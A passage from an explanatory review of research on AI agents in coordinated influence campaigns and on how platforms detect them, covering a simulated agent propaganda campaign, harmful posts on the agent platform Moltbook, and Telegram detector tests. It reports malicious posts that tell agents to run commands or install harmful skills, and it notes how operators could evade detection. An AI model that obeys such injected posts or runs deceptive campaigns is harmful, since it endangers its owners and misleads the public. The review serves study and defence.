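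The second version may also have given the agents more than their teammates' names. Orlando and colleagues write that they provided no explicit coordination guidelines, but in the appendix they describe the prompt that named the teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the gain may therefore come from the agents following instructions.

A simulation this small can show that a commonly available model is able to coordinate without step-by-step human direction, but it is much weaker evidence about scale. Ten agents have only 90 possible one-way links, and they used about 67 in the first version, which left little room for the other versions to differ. Each step took about an hour of computing, so the nine runs needed roughly 450 hours. The researchers later repeated the work with 500 agents and got consistent results, according to *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can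 Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026).

The main limitation is that the audience was also software, which a larger simulation would not fix. More than 80% of the sympathetic agents had adopted the hashtag by the time they had seen ten campaign posts, but a candidate's real supporters might ignore it, and the agents could not close the app. The extra re-shares did not come from a more varied audience, so even the simulated campaign mostly got more re-shares from the same kinds of users.

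The study did not remove any accounts, but its design suggests that banning individual agents would have achieved little if the operator could open new accounts and add their names to the list of teammates. The first two versions had no leader to ban. The third had the program that ranked strategies, but it was not one of the 50 accounts, so a platform could not have banned it. Without it, the team would have worked roughly as it did in the second version, where the agents were just as closely connected. A useful follow-up would remove half the team midway, let the operator replace it, and measure how long the hashtag takes to recover.

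Coordination left traces that a platform could use. Pairs of campaign agents overlapped in what they re-shared about three times as much as pairs of ordinary agents, whose overlap score was 0.11. The campaign agents' posts were also far more alike. The researchers recommend that platforms judge accounts by how they behave together. Luca Luceri, a member of the team, noted that aggressive bot detection could shrink a platform's count of active users, which gives companies a reason not to do it. An operator could also try to avoid detection by telling its agents to support one another less, but would then lose some of the benefit of having a team.

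### Harm in ordinary discussions on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like platform where most accounts are AI agents. Its forums are called submolts, and it had more than 1.5 million agents by late February 2026. People set up the agents and write files that define each one's beliefs, personality and posting rules. They can also post through an agent's account, and one analysis estimated that most active accounts may involve human influence.

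10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) used an LLM to classify 228,684 posts by about 39,500 accounts, collected between 28 January and 13 February 2026. The data show what agents posted on a live platform, but not what effect the posts had.

| Class | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 186,891 | 81.72% |
| Toxic, such as insults and hate speech | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative, such as false urgency or demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
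| Malicious, such as scams and theft of passwords | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, with no type assigned | 513 | 0.22% |

The four harmful classes add up to 18.28%. Most of that is the manipulative class, which is also the least reliable. People who checked about 400 posts disagreed with the model most often about this class, and 10a Labs warns that it may be too broad. Toxic and malicious posts together make up 5.2%. A security expert also reviewed the posts the model marked as malicious.

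Many malicious posts targeted other agents. Some told agents to run a command on their owners' computers or install a "skill" containing harmful code. Others offered free access to a powerful model through a server that could record everything the agent sent. These posts appeared in everyday discussions of trading, tools and automation, where an agent might look for such help.

Cluster-targeted action assumes that a platform can tell harmful communities from ordinary ones. The laboratory that mapped hate networks counted a community as hateful if at least 2 of its 20 latest posts were hateful. If Moltbook's harmful posts were spread evenly over its forums, and a platform applied the same rule to every kind of harm, about 90% of forums would count as harmful at any moment. If only toxic and malicious posts counted, the figure would be about 28%, and a different 28% might qualify the next day.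 The platform would be closing forums by chance, and there would be no separate harmful cluster to contain.

The real distribution of harm is probably less even. 10a Labs grouped popular posts by topic and did not report how much harm each submolt contained, so some submolts may be much worse than others. The "communities" in its study are topics, which an administrator cannot close. The study supports the claim that harmful posts appear among ordinary ones, but it does not show that Moltbook lacks harmful communities.

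On 31 January two Moltbook accounts, probably under one operator, published 7,179 posts in two spam campaigns, 4,999 of them in a single minute. These posts made up about 17% of the harmful posts in the dataset, and removing the two accounts early that day would have prevented most of the spam. Moltbook had not yet introduced its test for screening out human posters, although 10a Labs notes that people can get round it.

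Other harm was spread across many accounts. One group of cryptocurrency scams made up 3.32% of the malicious posts (about 112) and came from 112 different accounts. None of these accounts appears to have posted a second scam of that type, so banning each one after its first offence would not have prevented any of these posts. A platform would need to recognise and block the shared link or wording, or find whoever controlled the accounts. Whatever the platform did, the agents' owners could also protect themselves by not letting their agents run commands found in posts.

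Agents seem less ready to pass on hostility than to post it. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, studied almost 2.9 million Moltbook posts up to May 2026. Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, but only about 30% of the replies to negative material were negative, and 53% were neutral. This may be because commercial models are trained to be polite. Someone building a hateful community could choose a model that is not polite, or retrain one, so the result is a poor guide to such communities.

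### Operations that companies have reported

Real operations that use AI personas differ greatly in reach. Meta's August 2026 report describes one based in Israel that had about 248,000 Instagram followers, some possibly fake, and a Russian one that had about 400 followers across Instagram and Facebook.

Deleting the automated accounts that wrote the Israeli operation's comments would have done the operation little harm, because software could produce more. Real people followed the main accounts, so deleting those accounts meant that followers had to find the replacements. In an AI-run operation, the accounts worth removing first are therefore the ones that real people follow, whether or not those accounts direct anything.

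The Russian network had almost no audience, so removing it protected few people and was probably a small loss for the operator. New accounts are also easy to get, as the stockpile of dormant accounts that Meta found in Pakistan suggests.

If a single customer of an AI developer generates the posts for all the personas, the developer can stop them by closing that customer's account, until the operator switches to an open model like the one used in the simulated campaign. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has published a study that follows operators after a removal, so it is unknown how long the switch takes.

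## Detecting AI-written campaigns on Telegram

A platform that wants to act against a whole cluster must first work out which accounts belong to it, because real operators, unlike the Zurich researchers, do not name their accounts. The operator keeps any accounts the platform misses, and any ordinary users it includes by mistake are banned along with the cluster. Two researchers tested how well software can tell an operator's accounts from ordinary users by adding invented, AI-written campaigns to real Telegram messages. Most of the other evidence is field data on campaigns that platforms or researchers had already found.

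### Building a network from unusual similarity

Coordination detectors look for accounts that behave more alike than chance would explain. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because accounts can act alike without being fake. Activists, fans and news outlets covering the same event also post similar things at similar times.

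Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, set out a typical method:

1. List the items each account shared, such as links, hashtags or reposted messages.
2. Give each item a weight of ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item. Rare items weigh more.
3. Score how similar each pair of accounts is, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).
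4. Compare that score with what two equally active accounts would reach if they picked items at random.
5. Combine the evidence for each account and rank the accounts by suspicion.

In a group of 1,000 accounts, a rare link that five of them shared weighs 5.3, and a popular link that 500 shared weighs 1.1. If two accounts each shared one rare link and one popular link, their similarity is 0.96 when they have only the rare link in common and 0.04 when they have only the popular one in common.

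The fourth step matters because busy accounts overlap by chance. In hashtag data from a Cuban operation, two accounts choosing hashtags at random would typically have a similarity of about 0.2 if each used ten, but above 0.9 if each used 500. Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts in these data that both scored about 0.74. Chance would produce a score that high less than once in 100 times for the less active pair, but would usually produce a higher score for the busier pair.

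They tested eight versions of the method on nine state-backed operations that Twitter had identified. They scored each version by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best version averaged about 0.75, but ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where it usually ranked ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's own. The method also ignores accounts that shared too little to compare, which excluded about half of the operations' 9,822 accounts.

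### Invented campaigns in real messages

Telegram moderates little and publishes no data on what it removes, so researchers have almost no confirmed campaigns there to test a detector on. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) created artificial campaigns instead. They collected 1.07 million English and Russian messages that 195 public channels posted between March and August 2025, a period that included the war between Israel and Iran. They then added the artificial campaigns to this dataset, without posting anything on Telegram, and checked whether detectors could find them.

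An open language model wrote the campaigns, most of which had ten channels. Each channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. It also published either one or four posts a day promoting a fictional claim, for example that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys. The 20 configurations differed in wording, timing, number of channels, whether posts carried a link, and whether the campaign ran during the war or in a calmer period. The researchers generated each campaign three times and averaged the results.

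All five detectors count links between pairs of channels, such as identical posts. Four of them divide that count by the square root of the product of the two channels' post totals. Twenty matches score 0.2 between channels with 100 posts each, but 0.01 between channels with 2,000 posts each. Without this correction, large news channels ranked above the campaigns because they cover the same events as each other.

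Three detectors each rely on a single obvious signal:

| Detector | What it counts | AUC when the campaign left this signal | AUC when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | The same text within an hour | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | The same web address within an hour | 1.00 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Timing | Posts in the same two minutes, beyond what activity predicts | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |

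These detectors are very accurate when the signal they rely on is present, but close to chance without it. This is a serious weakness against AI-written campaigns in particular, because a model that writes each post afresh leaves no identical text to find.

The fourth detector looks for posts that share many words. It held up better, but its AUC fell to 0.63 for a campaign of only five channels and 0.74 for one whose claims contained no distinctive names. The fifth compares meaning by converting each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even when one is in English and the other in Russian. Its AUC rounded to 1.00 in all 18 configurations with four campaign posts per channel per day.

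In the other two configurations, each channel published one campaign post per day and the claims were vague. The AUC was still 0.94 when channels reworded a shared text and 0.87 when each wrote in its own style, but these figures make the detector look more useful than it was. If ten campaign channels ranked 11th to 20th in a list that also contained 195 ordinary channels, each would rank above 185 of the 195, giving an AUC of 0.95. Yet a moderator who checked the ten most suspicious channels would find no campaign channels.

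Average precision shows this problem. It is calculated by going down the list, noting at each campaign channel what share of the channels so far belong to the campaign, and averaging those shares. In this example the shares run from 1/11 to 10/20 and average 0.33. The actual average precision for the two quiet campaigns was 0.32 and 0.18. The ten highest-ranked channels included, on average, one campaign channel per run for the first campaign and one every three runs for the second.

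The difference probably comes from the campaign's share of each channel's posts, which was 4 in 14 in a busy campaign and 1 in 11 in a quiet one. The test covered two weeks at a time, and a longer record might give a detector more evidence. Real operations may be harder to find than the ones tested, since they can use old accounts and human writers and change their methods after being caught.

The study did not test detectors of machine-written text. They might help, because a simple classifier distinguished the same model's posts in a simulated network from real channels' posts with an AUC of 0.96. But AI-written text alone is not enough to identify a campaign, since ordinary channels also use AI.

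### Ordinary channels that look like a cluster

A platform that bans clusters has to set a threshold for suspicion. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector's threshold so that it caught 80% of the campaign channels, then counted the ordinary channels it also flagged. For busy campaigns, the meaning detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels. In the hardest case, the quiet campaign in which each channel had its own style, it flagged 16.6%. With 195 ordinary channels, that is about 32 flagged alongside eight from the campaign, so about four in five channels in the resulting cluster would be unrelated to the campaign.

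Even the 0.3% error rate would be a problem on a real platform, where ordinary channels far outnumber those in any one campaign. Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, collected messages from 15,537 Telegram channels and chats that discussed the US election. If the same error rates applied there, a platform looking for ten campaign channels would flag eight of them and up to 47 others.

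The errors were also uneven across political perspectives. The table gives the share of ordinary channels from each perspective that the meaning detector flagged in the hardest case.

| Perspective | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

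Different detectors make different mistakes. During the war, the detector that compares wording flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels (five of just eight) and only 8% of Palestinian or Arab ones. The researchers call these rates indicative. They attribute the pattern to aggregators relaying the same news agencies and state-aligned outlets repeating one another.

The study counts every real channel as ordinary, but nobody knows which of them coordinate. Earlier research found that Kremlin-related channels coordinated during the war in Ukraine, so the 16.6% may include a few correct detections of other campaigns.

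Neither possibility justifies automatically banning the whole set. A ban would remove much of one political community and almost none of another, on evidence that mostly shows who reads the same news agencies. Appeals would also be difficult, since each channel would have to show that it resembled the others for innocent reasons. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn against using any of these detectors without human review. In the 2020 disruptions, Facebook's investigators went further and collected evidence on each member before removing anyone. A detector can help such investigators decide where to look first, but for quiet campaigns they would still have to check many ordinary channels. Silva and colleagues' correction for popular items might reduce the errors among aggregators, but the Telegram study corrected only for how much each channel posted.

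### A simulated network where every detector failed

TeleTwin is also the name of a simulated version of this part of Telegram, in which a language model plays 100 of the real channels. Given a feed of recent messages, the model chooses what each channel publishes or forwards. The simulation also includes real messages from another 20 channels run by governments and state media. The researchers put campaigns into this network too, expecting a harder test than the first.

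No detector reliably found the campaigns. The meaning detector had perfectly identified the same kind of reworded campaign in real data, but here its AUC was 0.57 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it also had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary channels.

The campaign channels published about 45 cover posts a day, up from 10, which partly hid the campaign. But the ordinary channels were the larger problem, because one model wrote for all 100 and reacted to the same news in much the same way. Their median similarity score was 6.1, about 40 times the real channels' 0.14, so they already looked like a coordinated campaign.

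Researchers who test detectors in such simulations could therefore reach badly wrong conclusions. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also warn that campaigns on real platforms may become harder to detect as ordinary users write more of their posts with AI. This is a projection, and the simulation probably exaggerates the effect, because real users write with many different models and often without AI.

In some runs of the simulation, each campaign channel also appeared in the feeds of five ordinary channels. These channels almost never forwarded the campaign's posts, but 10 to 15 ordinary channels per run were persuaded and repeated its claims in their own posts, 24 to 50 posts in all. When the campaign appeared in nobody's feed, no ordinary channel repeated its claims.

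The meaning detector can mistake channels persuaded by a campaign for members of it. In both runs of the reworded campaign, it flagged 11 of the 15 persuaded channels (73%), compared with about 51% of the other ordinary channels. The gap is modest, and the detector flags too many ordinary channels to be of much use anyway. But a better detector would have the same problem if it compared only what channels post. A platform that removed every flagged channel would ban some of the people the campaign had deceived. Distinguishing them from campaign members would take other evidence, such as an account's age or who posted a claim first. The channels in this test were simulated, and they may repeat what they read more readily than people do.

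### Campaigns found on real platforms

Operations caught so far have mostly been cruder than the invented ones. *Digital occupation* (2025), a joint investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab and OpenMinds, describes 3,634 automated accounts that left about 316,000 comments on Telegram channels in Russian-occupied Ukraine. Only about a third of the comments were unique, even though the operators seem to have used language models to reword them. On X, *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found campaigns that relied on copied text and concentrated retweeting. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examines 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts that made 495 million posts on X between May 2024 and March 2026, and describes their activity as crude and commercial.

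These findings may make detection look more effective than it is, because researchers who search for copied text miss campaigns that don't copy it. DFRLab, for example, identified the accounts it studied partly by their high volume and repeated comments.

Its data also give rare evidence of how quickly operators replace lost accounts. On 3 September 2024, 124 of the accounts stopped posting, and 159 new ones became active on 5 and 6 September. DFRLab infers that Telegram had removed the first group. The accounts commented on other people's channels and had no followers to lose, so a replacement could immediately do the same job. Removing accounts one batch at a time evidently did not stop the operation.

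Some detectors avoid the wording problem by looking at how accounts post. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, used only the times of posts and whether each was an original post, a reply or a repost. Their models, trained on four state-linked operations on Twitter, reached an AUC between 0.90 and 0.94 on Reddit accounts belonging to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The AUC of detectors that used content fell from 0.98 within one platform to 0.81 when they moved from Twitter to Reddit.

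Most of this success came from the hours at which accounts were active. The agency's staff worked shifts on both Reddit and Twitter. Other people also work shifts, and a second operation kept the same hours, so the method can suggest that an account belongs to an organised operation but can't reliably identify which one. The labelled accounts were active between 2007 and 2020, when people ran most such operations. In DFRLab's data, the automated accounts posted at much the same times as real users.

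Tian and Rizoiu also examined 938 Telegram channels. Groups of channels that forwarded the same sources published original posts in the same ten-minute windows more often than chance would predict, although each channel looked normal when examined alone. Nobody has established which of these channels, if any, belonged to campaigns.

*Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram* (Kireev, Mykhno and colleagues, 2024) describes fake accounts, found in 2023, that answered users' comments with stock texts on the same topic. The researchers' software compared each reply with the comment above it and detected 97.6% of these accounts from a single message, 11.6 percentage points more than human moderators did. Comparing messages suits Telegram because the people who moderate a channel's comments can often see only a user's nickname. But the method depends on replies fitting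 the comments badly, and current language models are good at writing replies that fit.

Cinus and colleagues looked for coordination on X, Facebook and Telegram in May and June 2024. They compared links across the three platforms, but compared wording only within each one because the formats differ too much. They found connected groups on X and Telegram that promoted the same partisan websites, including Russian state media, while Facebook's groups remained largely separate. Accounts flagged for suspicious link sharing were almost never flagged for suspicious wording (the overlap on Telegram was 1.3%), so a platform that ran only one detector would have missed most of what the other flagged.

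Researchers used strict thresholds to avoid false positives, yet all 16 Facebook accounts that their wording detector flagged belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning media network. Its pages did coordinate, as one company's pages normally do, but the researchers found almost nothing misleading in their posts. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) suggests checking together whether the content is misleading and whether the accounts are fake, coordinate, and hide their coordination. Such a check would probably clear The Young Turks. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) similarly warns that detectors could label genuine activism as inauthentic, and reports that no single way of filtering the data worked for every signal.

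Combining signals does not guarantee more accurate detection. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) scored six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities on a combination of four signals. The pro-Russian channel Rybar ranked last, despite posts that were very similar in meaning, because it writes in Russian and shared few phrases with the English-language channels. Four of the six events studied had no Reddit data, and there is no confirmed list of coordinated channels to check the ranking against.

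Some of the best evidence is available only to companies. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) found that adding data on which apps accounts use to post modestly but consistently improved detection. OpenAI (2024), which can see what its customers generate, banned a network that used its models to write comments for Telegram and to debug the code that posted them.

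Finding a cluster also does not show how much it matters. Di Marco and colleagues estimated that coordinated accounts had little influence on how material spread on Twitter during the 2019 British election, but that some state-backed operations reached as many users as the best-placed accounts in the same network would have. A platform with few investigators could use such estimates to decide which suspected clusters to check by hand first.
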